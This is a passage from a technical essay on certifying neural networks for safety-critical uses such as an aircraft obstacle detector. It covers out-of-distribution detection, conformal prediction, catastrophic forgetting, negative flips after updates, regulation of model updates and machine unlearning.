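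Calibration can also be good on average but poor in particular conditions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) uses the example of a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, and proposes testing calibration on subgroups of images as well as overall.

### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise. A grey smudge three kilometres away could be a glider or an airliner, and more training images would not make it any clearer. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, as when a network has been trained on too few gliders to recognise one from behind, and more images would help.

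An ensemble, which is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, can help to tell them apart. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

If two networks both give glider and airliner a score of 0.5, their average prediction has an entropy of one bit and they don't disagree, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from noise. If one network gives glider a score of 1 and the other gives airliner a score of 1, the average prediction is the same, but the entire bit of entropy comes from their disagreement.

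Disagreement between networks is an imperfect sign of an unfamiliar input because, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, it concerns which known class to choose. As the training data grow, the plausible networks become more alike, and they may agree even about objects that none of them has learned. In an experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection based on this kind of uncertainty got worse as the researchers added training data. A million more pictures of airliners, gliders and helicopters could likewise make an ensemble agree on a wrong answer about the balloon.

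### What common detectors measure

Other detectors need only one network. Some use its logits, and others use its features, which are the outputs of the layer before the logits. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared about 40 methods, and the table shows results for five of them on a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Here the AUC measures how reliably a detector rates unfamiliar images as stranger than familiar ones, and random guessing gives 0.5.

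| Detector | What it computes | AUC, subtly different images | AUC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | The largest softmax score | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(zⱼ), the overall level of the logits | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Distance to class averages | How far the features lie from those of the nearest class | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Distance to neighbours | How far the features lie from those of similar training images | 0.711 | 0.902 |
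| ASH | An energy score after removing weaker features | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The energy score distinguishes the two sets of logits that softmax treats alike, giving 6.02 for one and 1.02 for the other. The score helped with very different images but not with subtly different ones. Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because the benchmark grouped the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they were for detectors. No method was best on every benchmark.

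Newer networks do better on many of these tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on a strong recent network, setting each threshold to flag 5 percent of familiar images as unfamiliar. The best detector for each test set missed 1.2 percent of the images in a set of unfamiliar plants and 16.9 percent of those in NINCO, a carefully checked set of unfamiliar objects. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best detector for each set after seeing the results.

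The best detector missed 65 percent of a new set of 655 images. These images came from ImageNet, where people had given them one of the 1,000 labels although none applied. For example, they had labelled a Denison barb, a kind of fish, "electric ray". Images that misled human labellers are an unusually hard test, but *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls subtle differences the hardest and most safety-relevant case. It also warns that some tests use a class from the training data as the "unfamiliar" one, so their scores may not reflect the detector's quality.

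Rozumnyi's team got better results from networks trained on images and text, which can compare a picture with any name. A language model listed about 20 close relatives of each known class, and the detector flagged pictures that matched those names too well. The best network still missed 51 percent of the unfamiliar objects, but only 6 percent when the researchers supplied the correct names. The network's features therefore contained enough information to detect most of these objects, but using it required someone to name them in advance. The aircraft detector's developers could list balloons, drones and paragliders, but the list would omit any object they had never thought of.

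Detectors may also flag familiar objects. When *OpenOOD v1.5* added distorted and stylised images of known classes, which a detector should accept, most methods lost more than 0.10 in AUC on the subtly different images. A detector might therefore flag an ordinary glider because of haze. The alarm would be useful if the network often misses gliders in haze, and otherwise a nuisance.

Results on photographs may not carry over to other data. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, every detector that had not trained on unfamiliar examples had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance. Most methods for camera images judge the whole image or a single centred object, and Houben and colleagues found little work on networks that must first locate objects in a scene. A distant balloon fills only a few pixels, so it may barely change a score for the whole image.

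### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose one frame in a million is truly unfamiliar. A detector catches 95 percent of such frames and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. At ten frames a second, it examines 36,000 frames an hour and raises about 1,800 false alarms. A truly unfamiliar frame appears about once every 28 hours. The probability that any given alarm is genuine is

(0.95 × 0.000001) / (0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.000019,

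or about one in 50,000. A crew would soon ignore the alarms, and an automatic fallback would hardly ever be off. Yet the assumed detector is better than most real ones. At 5 percent false alarms, the best detectors in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues caught 95 percent of unfamiliar images only for the plants.

Waiting for several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms, but by less than if the errors were independent. Successive frames are nearly identical, so an odd cloud that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. If the errors were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 8,000 frames, or four or five times an hour.

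Developers can also raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar inputs. To get one false alarm every ten hours, they would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5 percent of frames to one in 360,000. Results at 5 percent show little about how many unfamiliar objects the detector would still catch at the lower rate.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds and scoring rules cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that detectors measure the wrong quantity. A detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Class scores measure how clearly the network's output separates one known class from the others, and feature distances measure how unusual its internal representation of the input is. These measures can mislead because a familiar input may be ambiguous and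 an unfamiliar one may closely resemble a known class.

In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in training had required it to distinguish the two. A distance-based detector reached an AUC of only 0.537. Conversely, ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar but have uncertain labels, and score-based detectors separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUC of only about 0.6.

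To estimate how well a better detector could perform, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real developer would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier's AUC on a difficult test set stayed below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. No detector that used those features in the same way could do much better.

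Adding a "none of these" class helps a network recognise unfamiliar inputs only if the examples in that class resemble those inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

Density models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training data, have a different fault, which is that making them more accurate can make detection worse. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from the same distribution centred on 2. An accurate density model assigns −2 and 2 the same probability density, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would assign lower densities to larger numbers and reach an AUC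 of 0.92.

These results show that common detectors make some errors that tuning cannot remove. A detector can still be useful where unusual features and unfamiliar objects usually occur together, as with the plants. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) say in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection works reasonably well in practice.

It is also debatable whether a certifier needs to know where an input came from. Valentin asks whether a new combination of familiar features should count as unfamiliar if the network handles it well. A glider over snow might be such a case for a network trained on gliders over forest and airliners over snow. Safety depends on whether the output is dangerously wrong, and familiar inputs can also produce such outputs. Li and colleagues suggest that, for mild changes such as image noise, it is often better to build a network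 that handles them than one that raises an alarm.

### When detection can be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used the tools behind generalisation bounds to study whether any training procedure could produce a system that detects unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some procedure, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever unfamiliar inputs from a stated range appear later. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so the procedure gets no information about the unfamiliar ones.

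*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning to recognise unfamiliar inputs is impossible if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look identical. A distant balloon and a distant airliner may produce the same smudge, and no detector can label the same image familiar in one case and unfamiliar in the other.

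Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are far too many possible images for the guarantee to be of much practical use. But Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for unfamiliar images that clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

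Garov and Chaudhuri reach more favourable results with a weaker definition of learnability. Roughly, uniform learning requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every case under consideration, while non-uniform learning lets the number depend on the case. Several problems that are impossible under the uniform definition become learnable under the weaker one. A certifier would still have to work out whether a particular detector was trained on enough examples.

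### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring calibrated scores. It produces a set of possible labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, calculate 1 minus the network's score for the correct class. A large value means that the network did badly.
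3. Sort the 999 values and take the 950th smallest. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. For a new image, include every class whose value is 0.9 or less, which means every class with a score of at least 0.1.

If the scores are 0.70 for glider, 0.25 for airliner and 0.05 for helicopter, the set is {glider, airliner}. The guarantee holds because a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and 950 of them give a set that contains the correct label. The guarantee holds for any network, but a poor network produces large sets that are of little use to a pilot.

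The guarantee holds only on average across cases, so the sets could leave out the correct label far more often in low sun than in other conditions. Developers with enough low-sun images can calibrate separately for that condition, but they cannot do this for every possible condition. No method can guarantee a 95 percent chance of including the correct label for each individual image without further assumptions or uselessly large sets.

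Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because images from a new source are no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If developers know that low sun will be twice as common in service, they can give more weight to calibration images with low sun, but they can't do this for a kind of image they don't have. The balloon that scored 0.98 as an airliner would produce the set {airliner}, which looks certain even though the correct label was not among the options.

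The same ranking can set the threshold of an out-of-distribution detector and limit its false alarms. But a limit of one false alarm in 360,000 frames requires about 360,000 independent familiar images, and frames from the same flight are far from independent. This limit also does not guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of unfamiliar objects.

### Responses to an alarm

A correct alarm is useful only if the system can respond by doing something safer. It can hand control to a backup, ask a person, use another sensor or leave the conditions that caused the problem. Houben and colleagues suggest that an alarm could also trigger a switch between networks, such as from one specialised in city streets to one specialised in motorways.

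If the aircraft detector only draws markers, it could warn the pilot that the display may be incomplete. If it steers the aircraft, the alarm must lead to an avoidance manoeuvre, which requires knowing where the object is. A backup that held the current course could fly into the balloon. There is also little time to react, since two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 150 metres per second cover three kilometres in 20 seconds.

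### Evidence that could support certification

The more a safety case relies on a detector, the more evidence it needs that the detector works. Suppose a network alone makes dangerous errors at the level C rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. To reach the level B rate of 10⁻⁷, the detector would have to catch 99 percent of them, and the fallback would have to work every time. By the rule of three, showing this detection rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 independent dangerous cases without a miss. Level A would require about 30,000.

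Collecting or staging three hundred cases is feasible, but they must represent objects that nobody has foreseen. An outside team could choose them after the developers have frozen the detector, including both balloons and subtler cases such as a glider with an unusual tail. A new team would then repeat the test with different objects. Valentin proposes a similar check, in which developers withhold random combinations of features from training and test on them. The same detector, with its threshold unchanged, would also need to complete many separate flights with few enough false alarms for a crew to take each one seriously.

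If a detector passed several such rounds, EASA and the FAA would have test evidence for crediting it as a runtime monitor, at least within the range of objects the teams had tried. If each new team kept finding objects the detector missed, certifiers should not credit it with handling unforeseen objects, and designers would need a sensor that can detect an obstacle without recognising it.

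## Can a network be updated without losing what it knew?

If operators find that the aircraft detector misses delivery drones, its developers will want to retrain it with pictures of drones added. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so they can't assume that any earlier ability has survived. When a programmer rewrites one function of a conventional program, engineers can trace which other functions use it and retest those.

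### How new training overwrites old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network's abilities share the same weights. Suppose the developers continue training the detector on pictures of drones alone. Each step is then

w ← w − η∇L_drones(w),

where L_drones is the average penalty on the drone pictures. Gliders have no part in that average. A step that improves the detection of drones therefore counts as progress even if it ruins the detection of gliders, and no later step corrects the damage.

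Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a 1 until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a 2. After a single round of the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones correctly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first. The order of training caused the forgetting, since networks trained on old and new examples mixed together can usually learn both.

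### Replay, frozen parts and elastic weights

Replay reduces forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. It works well if developers keep all their old data, but a small sample protects only what it contains. Suppose they save a random 1 percent of their images, and 20 of the originals showed a glider against snow. The sample has about an 82 percent chance of containing none of those 20.

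Developers can also freeze the old network and add new parts for the new task. For example, they could run a separate drone detector beside the old detector and raise an alert whenever either finds something. The system would keep every detection it used to make, but would also produce both networks' false alarms and need more computing power with each addition.

A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), needs neither stored images nor extra parts during the new training. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). As *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) explains, EWC slows the learning of weights that matter most for earlier tasks. It does so by adding a penalty to the loss:

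L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, and Fᵢ is its importance, estimated from how strongly the network's predictions on the old task respond to a small change in that weight. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty squares the distance because the old training ended near a low point of the old loss, where the loss grows roughly with the square of a small change in the weight.

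Take a single weight for which the old task wants the value 0 and the new task wants 1. If the new loss is ½(w − 1)², the total is

½(w − 1)² + ½λFw².

Its slope, w − 1 + λFw, is zero at w = 1/(1 + λF). With λ = 1, this gives:

| Importance F for the old task | Final value of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

An unimportant weight moves almost all the way to the new value, and an important one hardly moves. At F = 1, the weight ends halfway between the old and new values, which may suit neither task.

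EWC works best when the new task can use weights that the old one doesn't need. Suppose the new task requires only that two weights add up to 1, and their importances are 100 and 0.01. The second weight then rises to 0.99 while the first stays very close to 0, so the network learns the new task with little damage to the old one. But EWC normally estimates each weight's importance separately, so it can miss cases where changing two weights together does harm even though changing either one alone doesn't.

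Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original paper on elastic weight consolidation (EWC) under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes the network slightly worse at learning new tasks. They tested it on handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels rearranged, a far simpler task than finding aircraft in a landscape.

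### Fine-tuning large models

Retraining a large model from the beginning is expensive, so developers usually fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller dataset. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers supplied from outside. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

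The researchers fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on unrelated tasks, such as general knowledge for the language model and opening and closing drawers for the robot. Among versions that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost a substantial part of them.

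The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its earlier ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this by the KL divergence,

Σ p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y)/p_new(y)),

which adds up over all possible answers y. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.3. Two updated models could both be right 99 percent of the time:

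| | A | B | Wrong | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| Update that builds on the model's own answers | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Update trained to answer B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.2 |

Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised training does, because it can reward only answers that the model already gives. Forgetting is reduced by this closeness to the original model rather than by reinforcement learning itself. Using a small image network, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

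The divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 percent in the language models. Changes in the weights, scaled by importance much as in EWC, explained only 58 percent in the small network. This suggests that limiting changes in a network's outputs would reduce forgetting more than limiting changes in its weights.

However, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) cites another 2025 study that found the divergence to be a limited and inconsistent predictor. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why larger shifts cause more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. There is also less room to choose a nearby solution for the aircraft detector, because each image has only one correct label. Its developers could still use the divergence as a warning sign if they had bought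 a pretrained model without its training data, because calculating it requires only examples of the new task.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that has been updated many times can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 percent early in the series to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network without hidden layers.

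One cause of the decline is that some ReLU neurons come to output zero for every input. Gradient descent can't revive such a neuron, because small changes to its weights no longer affect the loss. The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of little-used neurons to new random weights.

An aircraft detector updated every few months would take centuries to reach 2,000 updates, so the experiment matters more for systems that learn continually in use. Developers can avoid both this problem and catastrophic forgetting by training each version from new random weights on all the old and new data. Makers of aircraft equipment can do this if they keep the data that learning assurance requires them to document.

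### New errors after complete retraining

Even a complete retraining can break things that used to work. Suppose the old detector fails 500 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 400:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | 9,400 | 100 |
| **Old version failed** | 200 | 300 |

The error rate has fallen from 5 to 4 percent, but the new detector fails 100 tests that the old one passed. If those tests mostly show gliders against snow, pilots who fly among gliders in winter are worse off. Researchers call these new failures negative flips. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes them from catastrophic forgetting because they concern the same task before and after an update, whereas forgetting comes from training on something new.

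*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured how common these new errors are. Two networks that differed only in their random starting weights each classified 78.3 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, but on 10.4 percent of the images one was right and the other wrong. Replacing one network with the other would therefore bring new errors on about 5.2 percent of images without any gain in accuracy. The table shows new errors after other updates, as a percentage of all test images.

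| Update | Ordinary training | Focal distillation | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 6.44 | 2.35 | 1.70 |
| Larger network | 4.89 | 2.92 | 1.64 |
| Twice as many images per class | 3.98 | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| Twice as many classes | 8.05 | 7.37 | 6.72 |

The larger network reduced the overall error rate from 30.2 to 25.9 percent but made new errors on almost 5 percent of images. Starting from the old weights instead of random ones didn't solve the problem either.

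These networks make far more mistakes than would be acceptable in an aircraft detector, so their percentages don't apply directly to one. Yan and colleagues also compare new errors with the number expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently. In the detector example, that number would be 0.95 × 0.04 × 10,000, or 380. The 100 new errors are 26 percent of that, close to the 30 percent they measured when they trained the same design again.

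Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports new errors in more than 60 percent of cases for some combinations of update and task, and more of them when an update brings little overall improvement. Sheng and Lu studied updates to models with seven to nine billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved between 121 and 296, depending on the update, and the updated models failed 17 to 40 of these.

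An update can also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial changes in its input without changing its answer to any ordinary test. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs on which the old model withstood such changes and the new one does not. A mathematical proof that one version is robust therefore does not guarantee that the next one is, and engineers would have to repeat the verification.

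### Methods that reduce new errors

Focal distillation trains the new network to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for each training image,

(α + β × c) × D,

where D measures the difference between the two networks' outputs, and c is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not. In the main experiments α was 1 and β was 5, so imitation counted six times as much on images that the old network had got right. The setting matters: with β at 20, new errors rose to 6.94 percent, more than with no treatment.

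The ensembles in the table did better when the design stayed the same, but both the old and the new version consisted of 16 networks. Averaging many networks cancels some of the random differences between training runs. It also multiplies the computing needed in flight, possibly beyond what a small avionics computer can supply.

Adding classes remains the hardest case, and the drone update would do this if the detector also labels what it finds. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) that each new class reduces the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. Their method gives new classes a bonus during training. If "drone" receives two extra points, the network must learn to score a glider picture more than two points higher for "glider" than for "drone". The developers then remove the bonus, which leaves the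 old class with a wider margin. To keep accuracy on the new classes from falling, the network also learns from a second model trained normally on all the classes.

On ImageNet, this reduced new errors from 9.15 to 6.09 percent with almost no change in overall accuracy. Even so, the network classified about one in sixteen test images from the old classes correctly before the update and incorrectly after it.

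None of these methods guarantees a limit on new errors. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts an earlier attempt to write the limit directly into training, as

minimise the new model's loss, subject to (share of new errors) ≤ c.

To make the problem solvable, its developers relaxed the constraint into another imitation penalty, so training encourages the model to stay within the limit but doesn't guarantee that it will. The 2026 paper instead keeps the existing model and adds only the option not to answer. This can't introduce new wrong answers, but it can withhold correct ones, which would cause an aircraft detector to miss aircraft.

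Another option is to use the old model for risky inputs. Sheng and Lu tried to identify such inputs from each model's confidence and from the differences between the two versions. No single signal worked best for all tasks and updates, and they present the fallback only as a proof of concept.

### What regulators allow

The FAA's restriction to "learned" systems and EASA's restriction to offline training both prevent forgetting in flight, because the weights can't change there. A network trained by reinforcement learning could also be frozen before use, so the training method doesn't determine whether the system keeps learning. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, argue that a frozen network can meet every DO-178C objective at level D, where the standard doesn't require developers to trace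 individual weights. Even at that level, they exclude systems that adapt in operation, because adaptation adds "another layer of substantial complexity".

Freezing the network postpones the problem until the next version. EASA lists model updates among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to, and expects configuration control so that everyone knows exactly which version is on board. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that approval doesn't automatically carry over even when only the computer changes. The cautious approach to new weights is to repeat all the verification of the model, which is practical once every few years but much less so every month.

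American medical regulation offers a way to approve some updates in advance. Under a law passed in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts in such a plan:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each must meet;
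- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The maker of a program that finds tumours in scans could, for instance, plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. If the new version meets the agreed criteria, the company can release it without another application, though a change outside the plan may need one. How strict this arrangement is depends on the criteria. A plan that requires higher average accuracy would allow the detector update with 100 new errors, but one that also limits new errors for each type of tumour or scanner might not.

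Rules for cars focus on how manufacturers manage updates. UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and several other countries, requires a carmaker to have an audited system for managing software updates. The carmaker must record the software versions, assess whether an update affects any approved system and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. The vehicle must also be able to restore the old software or reach a safe state if installation fails. This safeguard does not cover a network that installs correctly but no longer recognises something it used to.

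In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and usually don't need permission to update them. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and press for a recall, as it did over how Waymo's software handled school buses. This lets companies correct faults quickly, but new errors may affect the public before the regulator finds them.

### How much each view depends on safe updates

The case for scale depends on updates the most, because it assumes that networks will improve as fleets gather data. However, every release that corrects one fault could introduce others. Learning assurance can work with rare updates, but finding a fault through monitoring in service is of little use if developers can't safely correct it.

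Updates to the network affect containment least. A monitor that measures altitude works the same way after the network changes. For the ACAS X safety nets, developers can simply build a new list of exceptions for each new network.

Catastrophic forgetting is a weaker argument against deep networks than it was, at least when developers keep their data and retrain from scratch. It remains a serious objection to networks that learn in use, the setting Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory is meant for. Critics have a better argument in the new errors that appear after retraining, because these make it hard to show that fixing one known fault has left the rest of the system as safe as before.

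Developers could test how serious this is by publishing a table of passes and failures like the one above for every release, with separate counts for each dangerous condition. An outside team should hold the test cases. To show that an update breaks fewer than one in 1,000 cases that used to pass, the team would need about 3,000 independent cases of that kind with no new errors, by the rule of three. It would need another 3,000 for each condition with its own limit.

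After a serious failure in service, investigators could also run the previous version on the recorded images to see whether it would have avoided the failure. If several years of updates produced few failures that the previous version would have avoided, aviation authorities would have good reason to approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does. If such failures kept appearing, each new set of weights would need the same scrutiny as a new product.

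## Can a network be made to forget a learned pattern?

Some updates have to remove a learned pattern from a network. Suppose reviewers discover, after the aircraft detector is approved, that a contractor mislabelled 2,000 of its 100,000 training images, marking distant gliders as "no aircraft". Or suppose a city bans right turns at red lights after its robotaxis have learned from thousands of recorded drives to stop, look and turn. In conventional software, an engineer could find the line responsible and delete it.

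A network has no single line of code that developers can delete to remove a learned pattern. Each mislabelled glider in the training data slightly changed millions of weights, and every later training step started from those changed weights. Even with a complete log of the changes, developers could not subtract the gliders' effect, because the later changes would also have been different without the gliders.

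### Extinction in animals

Psychologists met a similar problem when they studied conditioning. If a tone repeatedly comes just before a mild shock, a rat begins to freeze when it hears the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, which psychologists call extinction. A classic model by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner updates the strength V of the association after each tone:

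V ← V + α(λ − V).

Here λ is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the learning rate. The rule is a simple case of gradient descent on the squared error in predicting the shock. With α at 0.3, ten tones without a shock reduce V from 1 to about 0.03, so the model predicts that extinction erases the association.

Researchers now widely reject that prediction, according to *The computational nature of memory modification*. It cites the psychologist Mark Bouton's review of ways in which an extinguished response returns:

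- spontaneous recovery, when time passes;
- renewal, when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the association;
- reinstatement, when the animal receives a shock without the tone.

Bouton interprets extinction as creating a second memory that competes with the first. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* adds this idea to the Rescorla-Wagner model by letting the inhibition decay. An association of 1 and an inhibition of −1 cancel out, so the rat doesn't freeze. If the inhibition then fades to −0.4, the response returns at 0.6, although the association never changed. Erasure may still happen sometimes, as *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* notes. But an observer who sees a rat stop freezing can't tell whether the association is gone or only suppressed.

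### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Fine-tuning can suppress an ability in much the same way. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks of the type used for language to count letters in a string. In one version, the letter to count was almost always "a". They then fine-tuned the network to count "b", using strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

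The network's accuracy at counting "a" fell sharply. But when the researchers fine-tuned with small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought much of the ability back. A simple formula could also still recover the number of "a"s from the network's internal signals. Jain and colleagues call the small change that fine-tuning added a "wrapper" around the old ability.

They found something similar in models that write short children's stories. Fine-tuning against plot twists brought two versions down to twists in 12 percent of their stories, the same share as in a model that had never trained on twists. When all three then trained on stories with twists, the fine-tuned versions relearned to write them faster than the third model learned to. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned versions wrote twists in 56 and 44 percent of their stories, compared with 31 percent for the third model. After 300 steps, the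 figures were 69 and 81 percent, compared with 44 percent.

Jain and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task can accidentally remove a wrapper. If the robotaxi company fine-tuned its network to stop turning on red, fine-tuning it later on construction zones might make it turn on red again. Their experiments used small text models, so they don't show how likely this is in a driving network.

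### Exact unlearning and SISA

Because training involves chance, the same data can produce many different networks. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning as exact if training on some data and then removing them produces the same probability distribution of networks as never using them. Approximate unlearning aims to come close to this with much less computing.

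An inspector can't confirm exact unlearning by looking at the weights, because the same weights could have come from training with or without the removed data. The guarantee comes from correctly following a suitable procedure, which fits the approach of authorities that already rely on development assurance.

Retraining from new random weights on the remaining 98,000 images meets the definition, but it removes only the bad images that reviewers have found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 percent of a training set. Retraining without 80 percent of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm, because the rest still taught the network the same pattern. An approximate method called SSD, which weakens the weights most important to the bad data, removed one kind of planted pattern when the researchers had identified only 10 percent of the examples. Exact unlearning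 of an incomplete list can therefore do less for safety than an approximate method that removes the pattern itself. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an improved version of SSD for such cases, which reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. Both studies concern deliberate manipulation, and a contractor's honest mistakes may be less persistent.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a form of exact unlearning that needs less computation, called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". Developers divide the training data into shards and train a separate network on each. In operation, the networks vote. To remove an image, developers retrain only the network whose shard contained it. They can also feed each shard to its network in slices and save the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last weights saved before the image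 was added, which makes a single removal up to 1.5 times faster on average.

With 20 shards, removing one of the detector's images means retraining on about 5,000 images instead of 100,000. The saving disappears quickly when the bad images are scattered. If N is the number of images, S the number of shards and K the number of images to remove at once, the expected number to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K.

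| Images removed | Images to retrain on, with 20 shards | Images to retrain on, without shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5,000 | 99,999 |
| 10 | about 40,000 | 99,990 |
| 60 | about 95,000 | 99,940 |
| 2,000 | 98,000 | 98,000 |

In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made removal 4.63 times faster for shopping records and 2.45 times faster for photographs of house numbers, and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, removal was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each network had seen too few examples of each class. Starting from a pretrained network kept the drop in accuracy on another image collection below one point with ten shards. But sharding the later data doesn't help if the mistake is in the pretraining data.

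Sharding also makes rare situations harder to learn. If only 20 of the detector's images show a glider against snow in low sun, each of the 20 networks gets about one of them. Developers could instead put everything the contractor labelled into one shard, so that the faulty batch affects only one network. But if that contractor handled all the winter flights, the other 19 networks would never train on gliders against snow and could outvote the one that did.

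SISA was a response to privacy laws, under which a company may receive frequent deletion requests. An aircraft detector is more likely to need one large removal every few years. Its makers would have to verify the new weights anyway, so saving some training time is hardly worth a loss of accuracy.

### Approximate removal and its failures

Approximate methods are more useful for large pretrained models, which are expensive to retrain. The most direct one is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the unwanted data:

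w ← w + η∇L_forget(w).

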